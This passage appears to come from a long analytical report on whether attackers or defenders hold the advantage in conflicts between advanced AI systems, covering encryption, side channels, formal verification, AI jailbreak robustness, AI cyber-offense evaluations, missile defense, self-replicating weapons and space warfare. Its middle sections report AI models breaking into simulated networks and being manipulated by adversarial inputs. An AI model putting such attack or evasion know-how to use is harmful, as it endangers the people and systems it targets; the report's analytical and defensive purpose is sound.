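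Another method splits the data among many machines and needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. In 1988 two groups of cryptographers proved that machines with private links can carry out any computation together securely if an attacker controls fewer than a third of them. The attacker can't falsify the result, and it learns nothing about the other machines' data beyond what the result reveals. With 100 machines, these guarantees hold even if the attacker controls 33.

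This could be very useful to an AI system spread over many sites. But if every machine runs the same program with the same flaw, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over all of them. The answer also has to be decrypted before a machine can use it to steer a ship or fire a weapon, and a rival can attack that machine.

### Side channels

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation that reveals something about the data. It could be the time the computation takes, the power it uses, or the heat and radio waves it gives off. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long computers took to use them.

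A badly designed password check can reveal the password through the time it takes to reject a guess. Suppose the password has eight letters, and the computer compares them one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess with a correct first letter then takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, whereas blind search could take 209 billion.

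Side channels take away the exponential advantage of a long key. If a computer leaks one bit of its key per hour, a rival learns a 256-bit key in about 11 days and a 512-bit key in about 21, so doubling the length only doubles the time. Changing the key every day works much better, because the computer then leaks at most 24 bits of each 256-bit key and the other 232 stay secret.

Any ordinary computer gives off heat, but the heat helps an attacker only if it varies with the secret. A defender can write programs that perform the same operations in the same order whatever the key is. Distance also protects the secret, because radiation that spreads out evenly is a trillion times weaker at 1,000 kilometers than at one meter. Replies over a network still carry information in their timing, so the defender should send them on a fixed schedule. These measures slow the system somewhat and use some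 extra energy, but a fully developed system could easily accept that for its most important secrets.

### Tampered machines and supply chains

A rival that can reach the hardware may be able to change what it does. In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single faulty calculation can reveal an RSA key. A computer can prevent this by checking each result before releasing it, unless someone has also tampered with the part that does the checking.

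The tampering can happen long before the owner gets the machine or program. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, so its signature was valid, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

Reading the source code isn't always enough to find such changes. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a rigged compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions. Thompson's would secretly add a back door to certain programs, and would add the same trick to any new compiler it translated. Someone could read all the source code for the compiler and those programs and find nothing wrong.

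David A. Wheeler showed in 2009 how a second, independent compiler can expose the trick. The owner uses it to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again. If the output differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. The check fails only if the same trick is hidden in both compilers.

An AI system could also make its own chips, and destroy some of them to examine them in detail. If a rival has altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would miss all the altered ones only about 5% of the time. If the rival has altered one in a million, the sample would have to include about three million chips for the same chance of catching it. Inspection therefore works well only when tampering is widespread. When it is rare, it is better to have several independently made chips do each important calculation and compare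 the results.

### What a proof can protect

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program matches its specification, a precise description of what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the machine.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the main proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel could do, and a more detailed one that also fixed its data structures and algorithms. They proved that the detailed version never does anything the abstract one forbids, and that the kernel's C code never does anything the detailed version forbids. The code therefore can't violate the abstract specification. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified every step.

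This rules out whole classes of flaws, such as crashes inside the kernel and writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a kernel that meets the specification stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. Another proof extended the result from the C code to the machine instructions for certain processors, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler.

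The kernel had only about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. Roughly half of the work on the proof went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing had already found 16 defects, and the work on the proof found another 144. At the same rate, verifying a system with 50 million lines would take about 115,000 person-years, or more if the work grows faster than the length of the program. That is far too much work for people, but a large population of AI systems might be able to do it.

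A defender doesn't have to verify everything, though, because a small verified core can limit the damage when the rest of the software fails. A US military research program gave professional attackers control of an unverified part of the software on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They could not reach the flight controls from there.

The original proof assumed that the processor works as described, that the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory behave properly. An attacker could exploit any of these assumptions that turns out to be false, or could exploit timing, which the security proofs don't cover.

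In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The processors ran some instructions before they had finished checking whether the program had permission. They then discarded the results but left traces that the program could detect through timing. The seL4 proof used a model of the processor that left out this behavior, so the proof remained correct even though seL4 was exposed on the affected processors.

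Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, uses the same reasoning to argue that even an AI far more capable than any human expert can't directly break software that someone has proved secure, and would have to attack the proof's assumptions, such as reliable hardware. Defenders can then concentrate on the smaller job of protecting those assumptions. At the limits of technology, a defender could extend the proof's model of the machine down to the physics of each transistor. But every proof starts from such a model, and only measurement can show that the real machine fits it.

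The specification can also be wrong, just as the formal statements in the recent lattice proofs might not match the papers' claims. A kernel can meet its specification and still let a program do something the owner never meant to allow.

### Can a mind resist deception?

A proof requires a precise specification, such as "never let one program read another's memory." It is hard to see what a comparable one would be for an AI's judgment, because "never let a rival fool you" is too vague to prove. An AI system also has to take in information about the world, some of which a rival can supply.

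Present systems are not very robust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a way around the safety rules of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but several hours would not stop a rival with a planet's worth of computers. The tests are only indirect evidence about rival AI systems, because they measured whether users could get forbidden help, not whether anyone could change a system's goals.

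Great skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness either. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without playing Go especially well. Tom Tseng and colleagues later tried three kinds of defense. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat all of them.

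Go has simple rules and complete information, so one might have expected a superhuman player to be hard to trick. On the other hand, KataGo can't stop mid-game to work out why its opponent is playing strangely, whereas a more general intelligence might notice that something was wrong and respond cautiously.

Lohn gives reasons to expect the problem to persist. AI models have historically become easier to manipulate as they became more capable, and larger models give an attacker more possible inputs and more internal calculations to exploit. An attacker may also be able to test billions of attempts on a copy of its target, which nobody can do with a human expert.

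A copy of the system lets a rival test attacks in private. Suppose a fraction q of the messages the rival might send would make the system do what the rival wants. The chance that at least one of k random messages works is then 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is one in a billion, a rival with a copy can try a billion messages on it and has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Without a copy, the rival has to try them on the real system. If that system cuts off contact after ten suspicious messages, the rival's chance falls to one in a hundred million.

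A real attacker would search much more cleverly than this, so the true chances are higher in both cases. But encryption helps a mind resist deception by making it harder for a rival to steal a copy of it. This would still be true at the technology ceiling, where both sides would know the best general design for a mind but not each other's memories.

A system can also restrict what it accepts. A 20-bit message has only about a million possible values, so the owner could test the system's response to each one, at least if the system always starts in the same state. Such testing is impossible for a page of text, which has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. The safest arrangement might be to let an exposed component read outside input and pass only short, fixed-format reports to the parts that make important decisions. A verified kernel could enforce the separation.

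A report can be authentic, correctly formatted and still misleading. If a rival builds a thousand decoy ships, a working sensor will report a thousand ships, and a signature on the report proves only that it came from the sensor. Independent sensors and reviewers help if they would make different mistakes, but a hundred copies of the same AI might all be fooled by the same trick.

### How well present AI systems break into networks

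In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a test in which an Anthropic model attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

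AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that simulation before.

The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions make a big difference in an attack with many steps. Suppose each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who would then stop the attack. Even a model that never made a mistake would complete the attack in only 19% of runs, and a model that would succeed 30% of the time without defenders would succeed about 6% of the time.

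AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier one, it had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the computers in the network's research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

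Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of five months of expert work, but they don't give a fair ratio of attack cost to defense cost, because they leave out the enormous expense of developing the models and because many organizations could share one secure design.

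The network had automated protection on its computers, but again no person or AI was responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limitations. AISI had switched off some Windows security features for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and a router error let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. The models ran without their safeguards against misuse. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

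Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. The model scored 100% on attacking simulated networks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor. So these models seem to be much better at breaking in than at staying hidden, and good monitoring may be worth more than the AISI tests suggest.

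Defenders use the same kind of model, as Firefox's developers and Anthropic's Project Glasswing have done. AISI also used frontier models to test its own cloud systems, and fixed the configuration errors they found. The methods that required more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. A UK government article, *When AI leaves the lab*, warns that high scores in artificial tests don't necessarily translate to real defensive work, and presumably the same is true of attacks.

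### Why AI doesn't simply favor one side

Lohn collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might affect each. He concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict. According to the summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published his report, AI will, for example, make the digital world larger and harder to defend, but it may also reduce the number of network connections that defenders have to monitor. It can also take over tasks from fallible humans, but AI components are often vulnerable themselves.

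*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that the same AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another, and that offensive uses are often easier to develop because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense. The difference in coordination matters a lot when thousands of companies and agencies have to cooperate, but much less when one AI system controls everything it defends.

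One of the defender's main advantages is control of what Lohn calls the digital terrain. The defender decides which machines can communicate, how fast, and with whose permission. For instance, an attacker can't steal data faster than the network carries it. If an AI's memory takes up a petabyte (10^15 bytes) and the only outgoing link carries a megabyte per second, copying all of it would take about 32 years. A 256-bit key would cross the same link in an instant, so keys need stronger protection than bulk data.

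Many of the attacker's present advantages come from defenders' neglect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but says they exploited old weaknesses. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency's head blames years of technical debt (maintenance that organizations have put off) and a failure to adopt even basic protections. Many systems in the energy sector, for example, are so old that their designers never meant them to be on the internet.

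The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that none of this advice is new. An AI system at the limits of technology would have little reason to leave such weaknesses in place, but some of the attacker's advantages don't depend on anyone's negligence.

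| What helps attackers today | Where the advantage comes from | Would it survive at the technology ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws stay open for weeks or months | Slow patching | Mostly not |
| Old systems remain in use | The expense of replacing them | Probably not |
| Basic protections are missing | Neglect and poor incentives | No |
| Defenders must coordinate many owners | Divided responsibility | Not within a single system |
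| One success can be enough | The nature of some targets, such as secrets | Yes |
| The attacker chooses when and where to strike | The attacker moves first | Yes, but less useful against defenses that are always on |
| The defender must keep its system running and accept information | The purpose of the system | Yes |
| The attacker can practice on a copy | Access to the same design | Partly, if the defender keeps its own memories and settings secret |

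Slow patching might also remain a weakness for systems spread over great distances. If a system's sites are ten light-years apart, an update takes at least ten years to travel between them, however well its maintainers do their job. If a rival near a distant site learns of a flaw, it may be able to attack there long before the fix arrives. The more widely a system spreads, the more it needs software that is correct before it is sent out.

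## Who has the advantage in a physical fight at close range?

A rival that can't read an AI system's messages or corrupt its software may still be able to blow up its computers. If both are on the same planet, a missile can reach any target in about an hour. A projectile may take months to cross a solar system, but the defender can't move its mines, power plants and planets out of range in that time. The defender has to stop the attack, withstand it, or keep enough intact to rebuild.

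### Wrecking, building and digging

Wrecking a machine usually takes far less energy than making it. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), an early study of self-replicating weapons, uses an estimate of about 100 million joules to assemble a kilogram of product molecule by molecule. A one-kilogram projectile moving at 30 kilometers per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, carries 450 million joules. That energy could build 4.5 kilograms of machinery, but the projectile can wreck much more than that, because disabling a machine takes far less energy than vaporizing it.

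Planets are much harder to wreck. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, which is everything the Sun gives off in about a week. A defender can use the planet as a shield by digging. The depth to which an explosion does damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so an attacker needs about a thousand times the energy to reach ten times as deep, while digging a shaft that much deeper might take the defender only ten times the work. Attackers can do somewhat better by hitting the same crater repeatedly, or by using warheads that burrow before they explode.

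A buried system also needs power, and little is available underground. By Freitas's figures, visible sunlight provides 100 to 400 watts per square meter at noon, but heat from the Earth's interior provides only about 0.05. A deep shelter therefore has to store fuel, run slowly, or keep lines to the surface that a rival can cut.

### Seeing an attack coming

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). A projectile traveling at 30 kilometers per second takes about two months to cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The defender can use that time only if it detects the projectile.

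*Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that attackers have the advantage. An attacker could enter the outer solar system undetected, where about 70,000 bodies are more than 100 kilometers across, and send one toward its target. The attack could come from any direction, and the victim might not know whom to retaliate against. Branwen adds that if the defender broke up a billion-ton body of ice, the pieces would still have the same total mass and stay on the same course.

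This last point is right if the defender acts in the final minutes, but not if it acts early. Fragments that drift outward at 10 meters per second for a month form a cloud about 26,000 kilometers in radius. If the cloud is evenly spread, only about 6% of it would hit a planet the size of Earth. The defender could also make the whole body miss by pushing it sideways at 0.2 meters per second with a year's warning, or at 74 meters per second with a day's warning.

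The attacker can put a laser on the asteroid to destroy whatever the defender sends against it. Branwen points out that the laser can lose every exchange of fire and still do its job if it lasts until impact. But a planet has room for larger weapons, thicker armor and better cooling than an asteroid. Branwen considers it unclear which side would win, and assumes the worst.

Concealment is difficult in space because every working machine gives off heat. A square meter of surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts, so a one-gigawatt machine needs about two square kilometers of radiator, glowing in the infrared. A radiator at 30 kelvin would be much fainter but would need 10,000 times the area. A dark rock coasting without power is the hardest thing to see, though the machine that sets it moving gives off heat.

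It is easier to hide inside a planet. Heat takes on the order of 30,000 years to conduct through a kilometer of rock. If pipes spread the heat evenly, a cubic kilometer of rock could absorb the output of a one-megawatt machine for about 700 years while warming by only ten degrees. Freitas estimates that present instruments would detect machines spread across the sea floor once they gave off about 2 trillion watts. He takes this as good news because it would reveal a growing swarm early, but a system that used less power could stay hidden.

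### Stopping a thousand warheads

Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and the defender fires four interceptors at each. Every interceptor has a 90% chance of success, and the failures are independent. A warhead gets through only if all four interceptors miss, which has a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. On average, 0.1 warheads get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%.

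Now suppose each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender can't distinguish from warheads. Its 4,000 interceptors face 10,000 objects, so it can fire at only 40% of the warheads, and 640 of the 1,000 get through. The defender would need 40,000 interceptors to restore the original protection.

Shared failures can do almost as much damage without any decoys. Suppose each interceptor still works 90% of the time, but half of the failures happen because something about the warhead, such as a coating that hides it from heat sensors, defeats every interceptor. Then 5% of the warheads are immune, and about 50 get through even if the defender fires forty interceptors at each warhead instead of four.

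Decoys work because light and heavy objects follow the same path in a vacuum. A foil balloon can match a warhead's shape and temperature, and a warhead can hide inside a balloon of its own. But a balloon can't match a warhead's inertia unless it weighs as much. A defender at the limits of technology might spray the whole group with gas or pellets and watch which objects barely move. An atmosphere also separates them, because air slows light decoys more than warheads, but only in the last ten seconds or so before impact. A base on an airless moon doesn't have this help.

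### What present missile defenses can do

The American Physical Society, an organization of physicists, studied whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM or ten launched in quick succession. It concluded that no defense developed so far has proved effective against realistic ICBM threats, and that US capabilities will probably stay low for the next 15 years.

The main US system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The testers scripted the conditions. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart. The system has 44 interceptors. If it fired four at each object that might be a warhead, it could engage 11 objects, but ten missiles with one good decoy each would present 20. An attacker could also destroy or blind the few large radars the system relies on.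 A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers across, which interferes with radar.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office also says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The physicists partly accept this but expect an attacker to use better countermeasures. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) says that after about seventy years and more than $500 billion of spending, no US system has been shown to be able to intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

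Defenses against shorter-range missiles do better. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Israel and the United States seem to have intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets but did little damage, mostly because air bases are hard to destroy. A nuclear attack on a city would be catastrophic at the same interception rate, so how good a defense has to be depends on how much damage one warhead can do if it gets through.

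### The price of one more missile

In 1985 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze proposed that missile defenses be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding enough defense to stop one more missile should cost less than adding the missile. Otherwise, an attacker can defeat the defense by building more missiles.

Current defenses do badly by this criterion. An existing US interceptor costs about $70 million, so firing four at a balloon costs $280 million. Each interceptor of the next model will cost more than half a billion dollars.

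Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles during launch, before they release any decoys. But this phase lasts only three to five minutes, and most of the interceptors are over some other part of the Earth. The physicists estimate that stopping one solid-fuel North Korean ICBM would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten at once would take about 16,000. Each missile the attacker adds to its salvo requires about 1,600 more interceptors, because the attacker can launch all its missiles from one place while orbital motion keeps the interceptors spread out.

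The US government is nevertheless planning such interceptors for its Golden Dome missile defense. ПРАЙМ's *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that 7,800 satellites able to stop ten ICBMs at once would cost $720 billion over 20 years, or $72 billion per missile. The CBO put the whole system at $1.2 trillion. The Pentagon expects to pay $185 billion over the next decade, and the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, calls the higher estimates false. According to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), the CBO priced the system described in President Trump's executive order, not the Pentagon's own design, which it hasn't seen. Guetlein also seems to accept a version of Nitze's criterion. UNN's *"Trump's Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet*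 reports him saying that the Pentagon won't deploy space-based interceptors unless they prove affordable and scalable.

We can learn little from these prices about two AI systems that can both manufacture almost anything cheaply. The ratio of 1,600 to one is more informative because it comes from the speed of rockets and the size of the Earth. It would fall if interceptors were much faster, or if the defender used lasers, which reach targets at the speed of light.

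### Weapons that copy themselves

A self-replicating weapon builds copies of itself from the materials around it, so the attacker has to make only the first few. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler warned that tiny artificial replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." He also proposed a defense called active shields, swarms of machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. People would have to build the shields before anyone released the replicators.

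Freitas calculated how fast such an attack could go. He thinks the smallest practical replicator would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed the copying, a single replicator could convert the carbon in all living things into copies in about two hours. The wind would need about a month to carry copies around the world from one release site, but an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by using a million sites.

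Waste heat is a tighter limit. If building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 million joules, an attack slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. An attack that finished its last doubling in 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water. Freitas concludes that defenders who watch for heat would notice any such attack in time to respond.

The programmer Hal Finney, whose objections Lorrey (2000) quotes from a mailing list, replied that the 20-month scenario makes no sense. He argued that someone is bound to notice the replicators eventually, so an attacker would do better to go faster. Freitas's conclusion also depends on the replicators wasting energy. Drexler thought molecular manufacturing might in theory release as little as 0.1 million joules of heat per kilogram. By Freitas's figures, the last doubling would then take about 14 hours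 for the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, but physics may allow one, so the heat argument is much weaker at the technology ceiling than for early machines.

Exponential growth also limits how much a better detector can help. Freitas considers airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they black out the sky. Present instruments could detect the dimming at 1% of full coverage, about 3.5 hours before the sky goes dark. Air samplers sensitive enough to detect a population a million times smaller would add only about 10.5 hours, for a total of 14. His proposed defense is a fleet of tiny robots that together carry a net of extremely fine fibers down through the whole atmosphere in 24 hours. The fleet would weigh about 88,000 tons and start from a million sites, so nobody could build and distribute it in 14 hours, and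 it has to be ready beforehand. Once the sky is dark, however, the replicators run short of sunlight and stop multiplying exponentially, which gives a prepared defender time to catch up.

The longer a defense against replicators is delayed, the more machines it needs. If a defensive machine needs time t to find and disable a replicator, and a replicator needs time τ to copy itself, then B replicators stop increasing once there are at least (t/τ) × B defenders. With t at one second and τ at 100 seconds, one defender can keep 100 replicators from increasing. Unchecked replicators double every 100 seconds, so waiting 17 minutes multiplies the number of defenders needed by about a thousand.

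Freitas thinks a prepared defender has two further advantages while the replicators are still multiplying. Its machines don't have to reproduce while they fight, and disabling a complex machine takes less energy than building one. Both advantages mostly disappear if the replicators reach large numbers in secret and then switch from copying themselves to destroying things, so the defender has to look for them constantly. He estimates that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year would take about 1,000 cubic meters of tiny robots and 10 gigawatts of power, which is very little for a system that owns a planet. The harder problem may be recognizing a replicator designed to look harmless.

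An active shield could also be dangerous itself. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected in 2000 that it might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply that trying to block the research would mostly delay responsible groups working on defenses. They concede that the defenses will take significant effort to develop and deploy.

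Most of these scenarios involve replicators that eat living things, which supply both carbon and energy. A planet covered in an AI system's machinery would be a different environment. Freitas notes that ordinary rock contains little usable energy, so replicators living on it would depend on sunlight, and would need about 2.6 years to equal the present mass of life on Earth even if they covered all the land. If the owner's solar panels already covered the surface, the replicators would get little sunlight. They might be able to eat the machinery, though, because diamond, one of the best materials for very small machines, stores more chemical energy per unit of volume than any other known material that burns in oxygen. A defender worried about replicators might prefer to build from already oxidized materials, such as sapphire, or to keep its machines away from air.

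### Pathogens and walls

An engineered pathogen is a weapon that copies itself using its victims' cells. It can't infect a computer, but it could kill the people an AI system depends on or protects.

Vaccines and drugs have to match the pathogen, so an attacker can design around the ones that already exist, and developing new ones takes time. Physical barriers work even against pathogens that nobody has identified, because a change that lets a virus escape an antibody doesn't help it get through a sealed wall.

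High-grade air filters stop at least 99.97% of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. Two in a row would let through about one in 10 million if they worked independently. But if 1% of the air gets in around the seals, about 1% of the particles do too, however good the filters are. Adding more filters wouldn't fix that leak, just as adding more interceptors doesn't fix a weakness they all share.

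Barriers favor the defender only if people are behind them before exposure. A pathogen multiplies without further effort by the attacker, while the defender has to build and supply shelter for everyone at risk. Large shelters are cheaper per person because their volume grows faster than their wall area. They are also easier to find and bomb, so an attacker with both explosives and pathogens may defeat a shelter that could withstand either one alone.

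### War in orbit

Analysts disagree about which side has the advantage in orbit. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that attackers do, because orbit lacks most of what helps defenders on land. Satellites have nowhere to hide, no fortifications, and no supply bases nearby. He concludes that the way to defend in space is to counterattack immediately, which he calls a parallel offensive. He accepts that this gives both sides more reason to strike first.

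The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* takes the opposite view and blames the vulnerability of present satellites on poor preparation. It recommends measures such as armor, spare capacity, the ability to maneuver, and deception, and suggests using high orbits as a kind of high ground. This has some basis in physics, since an object falling to Earth from far away arrives with at least 63 million joules per kilogram, and a defender on the surface has to supply that much energy to send a kilogram the other way. But a high orbit gives this advantage to whoever occupies it, including an attacker.

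The disagreement is partly about whether to count single satellites or whole constellations. The space security expert Brad Townsend says of single satellites that "the bullet is always cheaper than the target." Van Son replies in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* that this no longer holds for a network of thousands. He puts the cost of a Starlink communications satellite in orbit at about $1.84 million, and the cost of a US missile able to shoot it down at $9.5 million. Destroying one satellite would hardly affect the service, because users would connect to another.

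Van Son compares a mass-produced satellite with a missile that nobody has mass-produced for this purpose, so the ratio of five to one could easily change. He also assumes the attacker destroys satellites one at a time. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the radiation it left behind disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Debris from one destroyed satellite can also hit others. Having many satellites therefore protects a constellation less if they share the same orbits and the same weakness to radiation.

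The satellites' function also matters. A communications network can lose many satellites because the rest can do the same job, but in a network of interceptors, only the few near the launch site can reach a missile in time. An attacker that destroys those few can launch through the gap while thousands of others are still working.

### What a defender can change

Physics determines the energy of a moving projectile, the need to get rid of waste heat, the maximum speed of a warning, and the paths of objects in orbit. These constraints mostly favor the attacker when the target is a single valuable site on the surface. But the defender can choose how many sites it has, how deep they are, and whether it can survive losing any one of them.

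Dispersal makes even a poor missile defense useful. Suppose an attacker aims 1,000 warheads at 100 sites, ten at each, and the defender has only 400 interceptors, each 90% effective. If the defender spreads them evenly, every site has four interceptors against ten warheads, and all 100 sites are hit. If it secretly gives 40 interceptors to each of ten sites, it can fire four at every warhead headed there, and those ten sites will almost certainly survive. The attacker can't concentrate its warheads on them because it doesn't know which they are. This defense would do little for the residents of cities, since most sites are still hit, but an AI system with a full copy of itself at every site would survive. For this to work, the defender must see where each warhead is going and distinguish warheads from decoys.

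Hiding helps in a similar way. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 1,000 buried sites, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in 23,000. In practice, the chances won't be fully independent, because the sites might all give off the same faint vibration or appear in the same stolen record. If there is a 5% chance that something gives them all away, the risk of total loss stays at 5% or more however many sites the defender builds. The defender can lower that risk by varying the sites' depth, design and power supply.

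The survivors then have to rebuild. If they can double their number every month, ten sites become a thousand again in about seven months. In a long war, their number still falls if the attacker destroys more than half of them each month, so the speed of construction matters as much as the strength of any one shelter.

A defender that has dispersed and buried itself well may be almost impossible to exterminate, but it may still lose its power plants, its factories and the use of its planet, which may be what the attacker came for. Copies of a mind can be stored a kilometer down in rock, but nearly all the energy on a planet arrives at the surface as sunlight.

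## Who has the advantage across interstellar and intergalactic distances?

A rival in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and nothing it sends can arrive for at least another 2.5 million years.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks delays like these give a prepared defender a large advantage. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), he imagines a war between a Kardashev III civilization in Andromeda and another in the Milky Way, with roughly equal resources and every technology that known physics allows. He considers lasers, relativistic projectiles and invasion ships, and concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender. He thinks a surprise attack could cripple a careless civilization but could hardly ever wipe out one that had prepared.

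Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast presented the same argument to a wider audience in 2026. Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist. Several of his numbers need correcting, some in the attacker's favor and some in the defender's.

### Focusing a laser on another galaxy

Millidge's lasers draw power from Dyson swarms, clouds of solar collectors that capture most of a star's light. Swarms all over Andromeda would aim their beams at one place in the Milky Way, putting 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. That is the output of about 260 million Suns, or 1% of a galaxy's output. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the beams could deliver in about 2 milliseconds. Millidge gives the time as 10 microseconds, and Wiblin gives it as a few microseconds.

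The size of the laser matters more. Every beam spreads out by diffraction, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture that emits the beam. The factor of 1.22 is for circular apertures, as the physicist Philip Lubin explains in *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016). Millidge suggests apertures thousands of kilometers across. At a wavelength of one micron, a 1,000 km aperture in Andromeda would make a spot about 30 million km in radius. A 300 km spot would need an aperture of about 0.6 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

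His own figure for telescopes, which obey the same formula, supports this correction. He says a telescope would have to be about 100 AU wide to resolve one kilometer in Andromeda, so resolving 300 km would take about a third of an AU. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also identifies the problem but overcorrects, giving a required aperture of 10^14 to 10^15 meters when the formula it uses gives about 10^11 meters.

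An aperture of 0.6 AU would fit inside a Dyson swarm the size of the Earth's orbit, so the correction doesn't rule out Millidge's weapon. But the aperture would have to be almost a third as wide as the swarm, and he expected one the size of a moon. Orion's Arm, a science-fiction site, calls a swarm used this way a Nicoll-Dyson beam, after James Nicoll, who suggested the idea.

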